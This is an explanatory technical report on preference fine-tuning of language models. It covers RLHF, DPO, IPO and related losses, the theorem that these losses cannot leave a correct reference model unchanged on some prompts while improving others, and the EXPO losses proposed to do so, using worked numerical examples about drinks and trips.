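# Improving a language model only where its reference model is weak

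## What preference fine-tuning does to a reference model

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. Developers start with a model that already writes fluently and follows instructions, called the reference model. They collect human comparisons between pairs of responses and adjust the model to produce more of what people prefer. The reference model usually handles some prompts well and others badly, but all prompts share the same weights and training loss, so training can disturb the good behaviour while it repairs the bad. Researchers have therefore looked for training objectives that leave the good behaviour unchanged and improve the rest.

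*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses a model small enough to write out in full, with two prompts and three possible responses to each. The paper gives these abstract labels, so in this report the first prompt asks for a drink and the second for a weekend trip.

| Prompt | Response | Target share | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink | Coffee | 0.6 | 0.6 |
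| Drink | Tea | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Drink | Cocoa | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Trip | Beach | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Trip | Museum | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Trip | Mountains | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The target shares describe a population's preferences. Coffee's share is twice tea's, so two in three people choose coffee when they have to pick between the two. The reference model's drink suggestions already match the target shares exactly, so an ideal update would leave all three probabilities unchanged. For trips, the model suggests the beach too often and the mountains too rarely, so an ideal update would move 0.2 of probability from the beach to the mountains. The training data contain comparisons from both prompts.

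One reason to update a model only where its reference model is weak is that fine-tuning can remove abilities the model had. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a loss of general capabilities as a known risk of alignment training. Researchers often attribute this loss to over-optimisation, in which the model keeps raising a proxy score after the score has stopped tracking quality. Fine-tuning can also reduce variety. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier measurements in which language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion in a population. Fine-tuning everywhere is also wasteful, since a comparison about drinks takes as much computation as one about trips and can at best leave the model unchanged.

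### From comparisons to rewards

The literature treats a language model as a policy π, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The probability of a response y given a prompt x is written π(y|x) and is the product of the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (words or pieces of words). The policy in training is π_θ, where θ stands for the network's weights, and the reference model is π_ref. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains that π_ref is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model imitates good demonstrations. π_θ starts as a copy of π_ref.

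A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen (y_w, for "winning") and the other rejected (y_l, for "losing"). The label records one person's judgement, and people differ. Xiao and colleagues quote disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two earlier studies, even among trained labellers. A model of preferences therefore has to predict rates, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward score r(x, y), and that response a beats response b with probability

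P(a beats b) = exp r(x, a) / [exp r(x, a) + exp r(x, b)] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a rate of one half. Coffee beats tea two times in three, which corresponds to a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69. Only gaps matter, so adding the same constant to every response's score for a prompt changes nothing.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model to the labelled pairs, choosing the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. They then train the policy to earn high reward. Xiao and colleagues give an example in which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another. If expected reward is the only term in the training objective, the best policy gives the first response every time, because its reward is slightly higher.

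### Reward minus β times KL

The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = the average of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), over responses y drawn from π_θ.

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The training objective is then to maximise, averaged over prompts,

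expected reward − β · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where β > 0 sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy to the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps responses diverse by stopping the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. *Advantage Matching* (2026) describes its purpose in much the same way, as limiting over-optimisation while preserving the desirable features of the reference distribution.

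The penalty gives weaker protection than this suggests, because the formula averages over responses that the *new* policy produces, and a response that the policy has stopped producing drops out of the average. Suppose the policy never suggests cocoa again and divides cocoa's share between coffee and tea in proportion to their existing shares. The divergence is then only log(1/0.9), about 0.105, even though the policy has lost an answer altogether. If the two policies were swapped in the formula, so that it averaged over the reference model's responses, the divergence would be infinite. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions during reinforcement learning. Raising β sharply reduced the divergence in the penalised direction, but the divergence in the other direction fell much more slowly; the policy had dropped some of the reference model's reasoning paths, and performance suffered.

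The reward term pushes the model to drop responses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL term only opposes, so the outcome depends on careful tuning of β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a theoretical warning about rewards that only mark an output as valid or invalid: if the network cannot represent the exact optimum, a small β drives it towards an ever narrower set of valid outputs, losing the diversity the KL penalty was meant to protect.

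For a policy that can represent any distribution, the objective has an exact solution. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, include a short proof. Fix a prompt and divide the objective by β. It becomes the average, over responses from π, of

r(y)/β − log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = log[π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)].

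Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and define

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective divided by β then equals log Z − D_KL(π ‖ π_r). Log Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π_r, so π_r is the unique optimum. It is the reference model's probability for each response multiplied by the exponential of reward over β, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. When β is very large, π_r is close to the reference model, and as β shrinks towards zero, all the probability concentrates on the response with the highest reward.

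The drink prompt shows what this formula does to a reference model that was already right. The reference odds of coffee against tea are 2:1, and the true rewards also favour coffee by 2:1. The preference for coffee therefore enters the optimum twice, once through the reference model and once through the reward. At β = 1 the optimum multiplies the two, giving odds of 4:1. Coffee rises from 0.6 to about 0.78 and cocoa falls from 0.1 to about 0.02. At β = 0.1, a setting that Hu and colleagues use for DPO in one of their language-model experiments, the odds become 2 × 2¹⁰, or 2,048:1, and tea is almost never chosen.

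On the trip prompt, the formula fails in another way. People like the beach and the mountains equally, so both responses have the same reward and get the same multiplier. The reference model's odds for the beach over the mountains therefore stay at 3:1 for every value of β. At β = 1, the museum's share falls from 0.2, which was correct, to about 0.11. The other two responses gain that probability in the same 3:1 ratio, so the beach, already too common, rises from 0.6 to about 0.67, while the mountains gain only about 0.02. These are exact optima with perfect rewards, so neither a better reward model nor longer training would remove the error.

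### The DPO and IPO losses

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The derivation runs the formula for π_r backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute for a language model. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. The preference rate can then be written in terms of two policies, and DPO trains π_θ to make the recorded labels probable under this expression.

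Two abbreviations make the result easier to read. The policy margin is log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x), the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The reference margin is the same quantity under π_ref. For one preference pair,

DPO loss = −log σ(β · (policy margin − reference margin)).

The loss falls as the policy margin rises above the reference margin. Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that falls along with the loss. Rafailov and colleagues report that training without this weight can cause the model to degenerate. At the first step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so their margins are equal and every pair has the same loss, log 2, and the same weight, whether it is about drinks or trips.

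Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) because DPO can push a margin up without limit when the data always favour one response. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with the squared loss (policy margin − reference margin − 1/(2β))². For a single pair, this loss is lowest when the policy margin is 1/(2β) above the reference margin, whatever the reference margin was.

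### Matching preferences or giving the best answer

The target shares in the drink and trip example have a general definition. The preference-matching policy, π*, is the one whose probabilities reproduce the Bradley–Terry rates:

π*(a|x) / [π*(a|x) + π*(b|x)] = P(a beats b), for every pair of responses a and b.

Equivalently, π*(y|x) is proportional to exp r(x, y). Hu and colleagues call this the BT-optimal policy and use it as their standard of success. The obvious alternative, a policy that always gives the single most preferred response, would answer "coffee" every time. On the trip prompt, where two responses tie for first, a slightly higher reward for the beach would mean that this alternative policy never suggests the mountains.

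The better of the two goals depends on the prompt. Xiao and colleagues want rates to match only where no single answer is correct and the response depends on opinion or taste. For other prompts, Rafailov and colleagues give the counterexample of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should not assert in half of its answers. For questions of fact, the sensible target is the single best response, so even if a theorem shows that π* is preserved, it is doubtful that π* is worth preserving there.

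Xiao and colleagues also prove that the KL-regularised objective does not in general produce the preference-matching policy. In their comparison of two responses, the optimum reproduces the reward model's rates when β = 1 and the reference model gives every response the same probability, which no real language model does. They first tried dropping the reference model and rewarding the policy for spreading its probability across responses. In theory this gives π* exactly, but it made OPT-1.3B, a small open model, stop producing natural text. The model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the tokens of a text are, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty. Nearly all strings of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model trained on real responses can't score those strings reliably.

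The revised objective brings back the reference model for some responses. It applies the KL penalty only to responses to which π_ref assigns low probability, and the spreading term to the rest. With Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the average divergence between the policy's pairwise rates and the reward model's fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57, while perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. So even a badly calibrated reference model carries information about which responses are sensible. But the improvement is an average over test prompts, so it doesn't show whether the policy's rates stayed the same on prompts where the reference model already matched the reward model's rates.

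### Strong prompts, weak prompts and what "good" means

Hu and colleagues turn that last question into a formal requirement. They divide prompts into strong ones, where the reference model already equals the target policy (as with drinks), and weak ones, where it is far from the target (as with trips). A loss has the preservation property if minimising it leaves the policy unchanged on strong prompts and brings it closer to the target on weak ones. Real prompts will lie between the two, but the clean division makes proofs possible. Hu and colleagues prove that a family of losses including DPO and IPO cannot have the property.

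The definition depends on what it means for the reference model to be good at a prompt, and the literature uses three standards. Hu and colleagues require matching preference rates, which is the most demanding standard because it constrains the whole distribution of responses. It is also hard to meet with full-length text. When Xiao and colleagues drew two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities under the reference model, one response usually had almost all of the pair's probability, whereas the reward model's rates were much more spread out. They suspect that response length causes this, since each extra token multiplies a response's probability by another number below one. Few real prompts would count as strong if the standard were applied to whole-response probabilities.

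A looser standard is whether the reference model ranks each preference pair correctly, meaning that its reference margin is positive. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) judges models by this ranking accuracy, and points out that under IPO the trained model ranks a pair correctly only if the fixed margin is large enough to outweigh any error in the reference model. A model can rank a pair correctly and still get the rate badly wrong. If it said "coffee" 99 times in a hundred, it would still rank coffee above tea. A model can also get the rate right and rank pairs "wrongly". One person in three prefers tea, so a third of the coffee–tea pairs are labelled "tea chosen", and the reference model ranks all of those "wrongly" even though its probabilities are perfect. A method that corrects wrongly ranked pairs will therefore push the model to change its answers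 to the drink prompt, even though by the first standard they need no correction.

The remaining standard ignores probabilities and has a person, an answer key or another model judge responses sampled from the model. In their language-model experiments, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each generated response with the one human labellers had chosen. This standard comes closest to what users experience. It also detects a failure that ranking misses, because a model can order the two responses in a pair correctly and still put most of its probability on a third, worse one. But a model can pass this test while giving acceptable responses at the wrong rates. A judge who sees one trip suggestion at a time will find nothing wrong with the beach and can't tell that the model suggests it 50% more often than it should.

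The methods differ in which of these measures they use. Hu and colleagues designed their losses around preference rates. Other losses treat a pair differently depending on the sign of its reference margin. Some methods use sampled answers to find and leave out prompts the model already handles. Counts of negative flips, the prompts that the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong, also rely on sampled answers.

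## The proof that common preference losses cannot be selective

Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that DPO and IPO lack the preservation property. A year later, Hu and colleagues restated the theorem in *Explicit Preference Optimization* with one added assumption. The theorem concerns the policy that minimizes a loss. It covers a family of losses, so tuning β or changing the shape of the DPO loss does not avoid it.

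### Two prompts with the same preference rate

The smallest case that shows the problem has two prompts and two responses, *a* and *b*. People prefer *a* to *b* 70% of the time on both prompts. The reference model gives *a* with probability 0.7 on the strong prompt and 0.3 on the weak one. An ideal update would keep the probability of *a* at 0.7 on the strong prompt and raise it to 0.7 on the weak one.

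Write s for the policy margin minus the reference margin, counting a as the chosen response. Seven labels in ten favour a, and the other three reverse the sign of s, so the average DPO loss on either prompt is

−0.7 log σ(βs) − 0.3 log σ(−βs).

The DPO loss is lowest where σ(βs) = 0.7, which gives s = log(0.7/0.3)/β, or about 0.847/β. The reference model's probabilities do not appear in this expression, so s is the same for both prompts. With two responses, s is the amount that training adds to the log-odds of a (the logarithm of the ratio of a's probability to b's). DPO therefore adds the same amount on both prompts, even though the log-odds start at 0.847 on the strong prompt and −0.847 on the weak one.

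| β | Shift s | Weak prompt, probability of a | Strong prompt, probability of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.396 | 0.781 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.845 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 0.7 | 0.927 |
| 0.25 | 3.39 | 0.927 | 0.986 |

At β = 0.5 the model matches the target exactly on the weak prompt, but on the strong prompt it moves from 0.7 to 0.927. The average distance from the target over the two prompts still falls, from 0.2 to about 0.11, so an evaluation that reported only the average would show an improvement.

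The weak prompt reaches its target of 0.7 at β = 0.5 only because the reference model happened to start at 0.3. If it had started at 0.1, reaching 0.7 would take a β of about 0.28, which would raise the strong prompt to 0.98. No β helps where the reference model overrates a. If it starts at 0.9, DPO at β = 1 raises the probability to about 0.95, although the target is 0.7.

### The family of quasi-convex losses

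Hu and colleagues call their family quasi-convex preference optimization, or QPO. For one preference pair, a QPO loss has the form

ψ( μ[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − μ[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)], β ).

The function μ, which can be any increasing function, converts the change in a response's probability relative to the reference model into a score. The function ψ turns the difference between the two scores into a loss. It must be differentiable and also quasi-convex, meaning that its curve never falls once it has started to rise, and so has at most one valley. Hu and colleagues regard a loss with several valleys as nonsensical, so they think the family includes every reasonable loss of this form.

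DPO and IPO both take the logarithm for μ, which makes the difference of scores equal to the policy margin minus the reference margin. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) keeps the logarithm and allows any convex function for ψ. Its framework, GPO, includes DPO, IPO and the older method SLiC. *Cal-DPO* (2024) writes SLiC's loss as a hinge, which falls linearly until βs reaches 1 and then stays at zero. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) changes μ instead. Its method, f-DPO, replaces the KL penalty with another f-divergence, a measure of distance between distributions defined by a convex function f, and μ becomes the derivative of f. When f(t) = t log t, the derivative is log t + 1, the constant cancels in the difference of scores, and f-DPO reduces to DPO.

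| Loss | μ(t) | ψ(s, β) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log t | −log σ(βs) |
| IPO | log t | (s − 1/(2β))² |
| SLiC | log t | max(0, 1 − βs) |
| GPO | log t | any convex function |
| f-DPO | f′(t) | −log σ(βs) |

The theorem does not apply to some well-known methods. SimPO drops the reference model from the loss, and KTO learns from single responses that people have marked good or bad, rather than from pairs.

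All the losses in the table hold the policy to the reference model in the same way on every prompt. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, sets out how Tang and colleagues split a GPO loss near s = 0 into two terms. One is proportional to s and pulls the policy toward the chosen response. The other is proportional to s² and penalises movement in either direction. For DPO in the two-prompt example, the average loss is approximately

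log 2 − 0.2βs + β²s²/8.

The 0.2 comes from the 70% preference rate. The quadratic term is lowest at the reference model, whether the reference model is right or wrong. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes a related point about measurement, finding that the natural measure of accuracy for DPO is agreement between people's judgements and the policy's reweighting of responses relative to the reference model. By that measure, a policy that rightly kept the reference model's behaviour on the strong prompt would express no preference there.

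### The theorem and its proof

The formal version makes four assumptions:

1. Every prompt is either strong, so that π_ref = π*, or weak, so that π_ref differs from π*.
2. The data for each prompt compare a single pair of responses.
3. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with every rate strictly between 0 and 1.
4. At least one strong prompt and one weak prompt have the same preference rate.

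For any ψ, μ and β, if the policy that minimises the resulting QPO loss is closer to π* on the weak prompts than the reference model was, then it differs from π* on the strong ones. The theorem holds for any measure of distance.

The proof is by contradiction. Let s now stand for the difference of μ-scores between responses a and b, and let p be the rate at which people prefer a. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of s, so each prompt contributes

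p · ψ(s, β) + (1 − p) · ψ(−s, β)

to the average loss. A policy free to represent any distribution can choose s separately for each prompt, so the loss reaches its minimum prompt by prompt.

Take the weak and strong prompts that share a preference rate, and suppose that minimising the loss improves the policy on the weak one. The policy must then differ from the reference model on that prompt, so one of the two responses has gained probability and the other has lost it. Because μ is increasing, s cannot be zero, and the expression above must therefore have its minimum somewhere other than zero.

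Suppose the same loss also preserves the strong prompt. The policy then equals the reference model on that prompt, so both probability ratios are 1 and s is zero. The expression must therefore have its minimum at zero. But p, ψ and β are the same for both prompts, so the expression is also the same, and its minimum would have to be both at zero and away from zero. This is a contradiction only if the minimum is unique, as it is for DPO and IPO at every rate the theorem allows.

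The 2024 version lacked the assumption about a shared preference rate, and without it the statement is false. Suppose people split evenly on the strong prompt and the reference model gives each response half the time. DPO's shift is then log(0.5/0.5)/β = 0, so DPO leaves the model unchanged on that prompt while improving it on a weak prompt with a 70% rate. Adding the assumption weakens the result only slightly where ψ is convex and smooth at zero, as in all the named losses above. The slope of each prompt's contribution at s = 0 is (2p − 1) times the slope of ψ there. If ψ is flat at zero, the reference model already minimises the loss on every prompt, so there is nothing to gain from training. If ψ has a nonzero slope there, the minimum lies away from zero on every prompt where preferences are uneven. DPO therefore changes the model on every strong prompt except those on which people are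 evenly divided, whether or not a weak prompt shares the rate.

Hu and colleagues say they restrict the proof to one pair per prompt for convenience. That is right for DPO, because its exact optimum, the reference model's probabilities times exp(r/β), applies to any number of responses. It already did harm in the drink prompt, which has three. Having more than two responses also adds a problem. The loss depends only on how the two responses in a pair change relative to each other, so both can lose probability to a third response that no labeller compared.

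When μ is the logarithm, the choice of ψ does not affect the trade-off between the two prompts. Moving the weak prompt from 0.3 to 0.7 requires a shift of 1.69, which moves the strong prompt to 0.927 under DPO, IPO or any other GPO loss. A different μ changes the numbers slightly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, gives f-DPO the function μ(t) = log[2t/(1 + t)]. With this μ and β = 1, the weak prompt still reaches exactly 0.7, and the strong prompt ends at about 0.904.

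A loss can fall outside the theorem only if it uses the reference model in some way other than through s. MIPO and HyPO do this by treating a pair differently depending on its reference margin, and the EXPO losses by comparing the policy directly with people's preferences.

Changing the labels would also work, without changing the loss. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee et al., 2025) shows that DPO's log-ratio is the uniquely optimal form when the labels encode the information needed to turn the reference model into the target. In the two-prompt case, such labels would favour response a 50% of the time on the strong prompt, where nothing needs to change, and 84.5% of the time on the weak one. DPO at β = 1 would then reach 0.7 on both. But ordinary labellers report which response they like better. To produce the other kind of label, they would have to know how often the model already gives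 each response.

### Lowering β leads to the single best response

Lowering β weakens the reference model's influence on the policy. Hu and colleagues define two criteria to test whether this moves the policy towards the preference-matching policy, π*. Both require the minimiser to approach the reference model when β is large. The strong interpolation criterion also requires it to approach π* as β falls towards zero, with intermediate policies in between. Under the weak interpolation criterion, it instead approaches a policy that always gives the single most preferred response.

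If every preference rate lies strictly between 0 and 1, DPO meets the weak criterion but fails the strong one. The same is true of IPO even without that condition, because the reward used to derive it is a win rate and so cannot exceed 1. Hu and colleagues also prove that no QPO loss meets the strong criterion.

Both papers write out the argument for the logarithmic case. At a given β, the minimiser multiplies the reference model's odds for a pair by some factor. If the factor is finite, the result still depends on the reference model's odds, including their errors. The target does not depend on the reference model, so reaching it from every starting point would require removing that dependence. Only an infinite factor can do this, but it also makes the policy's odds infinite, which gives one response all the probability.

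In the two-prompt example, the probability of a exceeds 0.999 on both prompts by the time β has fallen to 0.1. On the weak prompt, it passes through the correct value of 0.7 along the way, but no single β gives the correct probability on both prompts, because the probability on the strong prompt leaves its target as soon as β is finite.

### Whether the shift counts as damage

A developer who wants high reward could reasonably welcome all of this. More people prefer a than prefer b, so raising the probability of a from 0.7 to 0.845 on the strong prompt raises the expected reward. It also raises the model's win rate, the usual measure in benchmark comparisons. If judges have the same preferences as the population and split ties evenly, the shifted policy beats the reference model about 53% of the time on this prompt, where it is supposed to be worse.

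Individual users may also gain from a policy that always answers a. If someone from this population submits the strong prompt once, that policy gives their favourite answer 70% of the time, while a policy that matches preference rates does so 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

The objection does not refute the proof, but it assumes a target to which the proof does not apply. Hu and colleagues require every probability in the target policy to lie strictly between 0 and 1, which rules out always giving the best response. If that were the target, a reference model at 0.7 would still have room to improve, so the prompt would not count as strong. The shift is therefore damage only if the goal is to match preference rates, or at least to keep a particular spread of answers.

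Hu and colleagues base their reply on variety of output. They imagine three possible responses. People like two of them almost equally and strongly dislike the third. A preference-matching policy gives the first two about equally often and mostly avoids the third, while a policy that only maximises reward always gives the one people like slightly more. Hu and colleagues concede that a reward-maximising policy may be desirable in some cases, and that how much the strong criterion matters depends on the application.

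Their example is convincing for near-ties, where keeping the second response loses almost no reward and serves nearly half the population, but less convincing for the response that people dislike. If the target shares were 48%, 47% and 5%, a preference-matching policy would give the bad answer one time in twenty, and few developers would want to preserve that behaviour.

The loss of variety also appears in trained models. *Beyond Reverse KL* compared several divergences and found that the KL penalty behind DPO typically gave the best alignment but reduced the diversity of generated text. Developers who care about both therefore face a trade-off. The theorem shows only that no QPO loss can preserve a good spread of answers on one prompt while correcting the answers on another with the same preference rate.

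### Pairs with a single label

The theorem assumes that the data reveal preference rates between 0 and 1, but many datasets do not. In Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, for example, a prompt typically has two responses and one label, so the observed rate for the chosen response is 100%.

DPO's loss on such a pair, −log σ(βs), keeps falling towards zero as s grows. The policy can make s arbitrarily large by driving the probability of the rejected response to zero, whatever the reference model. The reference model therefore has no influence at the minimum, whatever positive value β takes. Hu and colleagues show that the same holds for every valid f-DPO loss.

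The consequences for a strong prompt are worse than in the theorem. Three labellers in ten prefer b, so the reference model is right to answer a 70% of the time. But if a labeller who prefers b supplies the only label for that prompt, the minimising policy always answers b.

IPO does better here because its target for s, 1/(2β), is finite. At β = 1, a single label for a raises the probability of a on the strong prompt from 0.7 to about 0.79, and a single label for b lowers it to about 0.59. The result still depends on the reference model, but one person's preference has changed a probability that was already correct.

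Language models trained with DPO do not usually depart from their reference models this completely, and a larger β does keep them closer. Hu and colleagues attribute this to limits on training, which their theorem about minimisers does not include.

### Early stopping and limited capacity

Real training never searches over every possible policy. The network has a fixed size, developers often stop after one pass through the data, and techniques such as weight decay penalise large weights. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) notes that DPO's closed-form solution assumes realizability, meaning roughly that the model can represent the derivation's optimal policy.

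Hu and colleagues prove that once such constraints apply, DPO and RLHF with a perfect reward can lead to different policies. They take two responses that are equally likely under the reference model and set β = 1. RLHF then minimises D_KL(π_θ ‖ π*), and DPO minimises D_KL(π* ‖ π_θ). Both divergences are zero at π*, so an unconstrained policy reaches π* under either method. When the policy cannot reach π*, RLHF tends to concentrate on the likeliest responses and DPO tends to cover all of them. In a simulation with three responses, the two methods gave almost identical results without a penalty on the policy, but very different results as the researchers strengthened a penalty that imitated weight decay. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) develops the point and derives DPO from a simple Gaussian model, without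 relying on RLHF.

None of this makes DPO selective. If the two prompts in the example have separate parameters, their shifts start at zero and follow the same path during gradient descent. This is because the slope of the loss depends only on s and the preference rate. Stopping early therefore acts like raising β. If training stops when the weak prompt reaches 0.5, the strong one will be at 0.845, as in the table.

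Hu and colleagues do find one way in which the reference model changes DPO's behaviour under constraints. Up to a constant, the loss on a pair is log(γ + v), where γ is the reference model's odds for the rejected response over the chosen one, raised to the power β, and v is the same quantity for the policy. Where the reference model ranks the pair wrongly, γ is large and the loss is closer to linear in v. They compare γ to a noise level in robust statistics. But this describes the loss as a function of the odds, and as a function of the policy margin it still starts with the same slope on every pair, as on the drink and trip prompts.

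In a real network the prompts share weights, so the shifts are no longer equal. An update for the weak prompt can shift the strong one in either direction, and labels on similar prompts can partly combine into something like a preference rate, which makes the single-label problem less severe. The theorem does not predict how far a particular model will drift. Even a loss that has the preservation property can fail if the model's capacity is limited. For example, if training could adjust only one shared bias towards a, both prompts would get the same shift under any loss.

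## Losses built to preserve a good reference model: proof and simulation

DPO trains the policy's change from the reference model to fit human preference rates, so the policy has to change even when the reference model already matches those rates. Hu and colleagues avoid the impossibility theorem with two losses that fit the policy itself to the rates. They call this approach explicit preference optimization, or EXPO.

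Both losses use the rate at which a policy favours one response over another:

p_θ(a beats b) = π_θ(a|x) / [π_θ(a|x) + π_θ(b|x)].

p_ref is the reference model's probability of a divided by its combined probability of a and b, and p* is the rate at which people prefer a to b. On the drink prompt, the reference model suggests coffee with probability 0.6 and tea with probability 0.3, so p_ref for coffee over tea is 2/3. p* is also 2/3, so there is no error for a loss that compares these numbers directly to correct.

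### The compositional loss

Hu and colleagues published the first of the two losses in 2024 as TYPO ("tame your preference optimization") and renamed it the compositional EXPO loss in 2025. It is the sum of a supervised term, which learns from labelled pairs, and an unsupervised term, which keeps the policy close to the reference model.

The supervised term begins as the KL divergence of the policy's preference rates from the human ones. For a single pair, let p be the human rate for a over b and q the policy's rate. The divergence is

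p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Training can't change p, so the only part that matters is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). A labeller chooses a with probability p, in which case the policy's rate for the chosen response is q. Otherwise the labeller chooses b, and the policy's rate for the chosen response is 1 − q. The expression is therefore the average of −log p_θ(y_w beats y_l) over labels, and for one labelled pair this gives

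supervised term = log(1 + π_θ(y_l|x) / π_θ(y_w|x)).

A developer can compute this from a single label without knowing p.

The supervised term also equals −log σ(policy margin), which is the DPO loss at β = 1 without the reference margin. A short calculation, which is in neither paper, shows why this omission matters. On the strong prompt of the two-prompt example, the model gives a with probability 0.7. Each label is weighted by the policy's probability of the response that lost, so a label for a pushes the log-odds of a up with weight 0.3, and a label for b pushes them down with weight 0.7. Seven labels in ten favour a, so the average upward push (0.7 × 0.3) and the average downward push (0.3 × 0.7) are both 0.21 and cancel. Under DPO, every label has the same weight at the first step, so the seven labels for a outweigh the three for b and the model's probability of a rises above 0.7. On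 the weak prompt, where the model starts at 0.3, the supervised term pushes up by 0.49 and down by 0.09, so the model moves towards a, as it should.

The unsupervised term is D_KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). This is RLHF's penalty with the two policies swapped, so it becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to a response the reference model can produce. Up to a constant that doesn't depend on θ, the term is the average of −log π_θ(y|x) over responses sampled from the reference model. This is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss, with the reference model's outputs as the demonstrations. Developers can collect these outputs before training, even for prompts without preference labels, whereas RLHF needs new samples from the policy as it changes.

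The full loss, averaged over the data, is

log(1 + π_θ(y_l|x) / π_θ(y_w|x)) + λ · D_KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ),

where λ is zero or more.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) derives almost the same supervised term from a different starting point. It assumes that an ideal language model underlies the labels, and it seeks the policy that makes the recorded labels most probable. Its preference model raises each response probability to a power γ, usually below 1, and its penalty uses RLHF's direction of the KL divergence. When γ = 1, the supervised terms are identical. The direction of the divergence makes no difference on a strong prompt, because both divergences are zero when the policy equals the reference model.

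### The regression loss

The second loss is closer in form to IPO. It sets a target rate for each pair, a weighted average of the reference model's rate and the human rate, and penalises the squared distance from it:

(p_θ − [λ p_ref + (1 − λ) p*])².

Here λ runs from 0 to 1. The averaging makes sense because all three quantities are probabilities of the same event.

The difficulty is that p* is unknown. Hu and colleagues replace it with the label, which means putting 1 where the human rate for the chosen response should be. To see why this works, fix a pair and write r for the reference model's rate for a over b. If the labeller chooses a, the loss is

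(q − λr − (1 − λ))².

If the labeller chooses b, every rate has to refer to b, so q becomes 1 − q and r becomes 1 − r. The expression inside the square is then (1 − q) − λ(1 − r) − (1 − λ), which simplifies to λr − q, and the loss is (q − λr)². The first case occurs with probability p, so the average loss is

p(q − λr − (1 − λ))² + (1 − p)(q − λr)²
= (q − [λr + (1 − λ)p])² + (1 − λ)² p(1 − p).

The first part of the last line is the loss with the true human rate. The second part does not contain q, so it has no effect on training. Both versions of the loss therefore have the same minimum and, on average, the same gradient. As usual with squared error, the best single prediction for a quantity that is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0 is its average.

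The substitution works only because the loss averages probabilities. Hu and colleagues considered a version closer to IPO that averages log-odds, but found no usable way to train it. A human rate of 0.7 has log-odds of 0.847, but a single label corresponds to a rate of 1 or 0, whose log-odds are infinite. They also expect the regression loss to be more stable than IPO. IPO's squared error contains the reference margin and the constant 1/(2β), either of which can be very large, while every quantity in the regression loss lies between 0 and 1.

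### Why strong prompts keep their probabilities

On a strong prompt, the reference model equals π*. The supervised term of the compositional loss is lowest at π*, because there the policy's rates match the human ones. The unsupervised term is lowest at π_ref, which is the same policy on this prompt, so changing λ, which only sets the terms' relative weight, does not move the minimum. On a weak prompt, the two terms have different minimisers, and the best policy is a compromise between them. The regression loss has the same property on strong prompts, because any weighted average of p_ref and p* equals p* when the two are equal.

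This is Hu and colleagues' full proof that EXPO has the preservation property. The theorem against DPO and its relatives relied on strong and weak prompts having the same loss curve whenever they had the same human preference rate. Here p_ref enters the curve separately, so the curves differ.

In the two-prompt example, people prefer a 70% of the time on both prompts, and the reference model gives a with probability 0.7 on the strong prompt and 0.3 on the weak one. With the regression loss at λ = 0.2, the targets are

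strong prompt: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.70,
weak prompt: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62.

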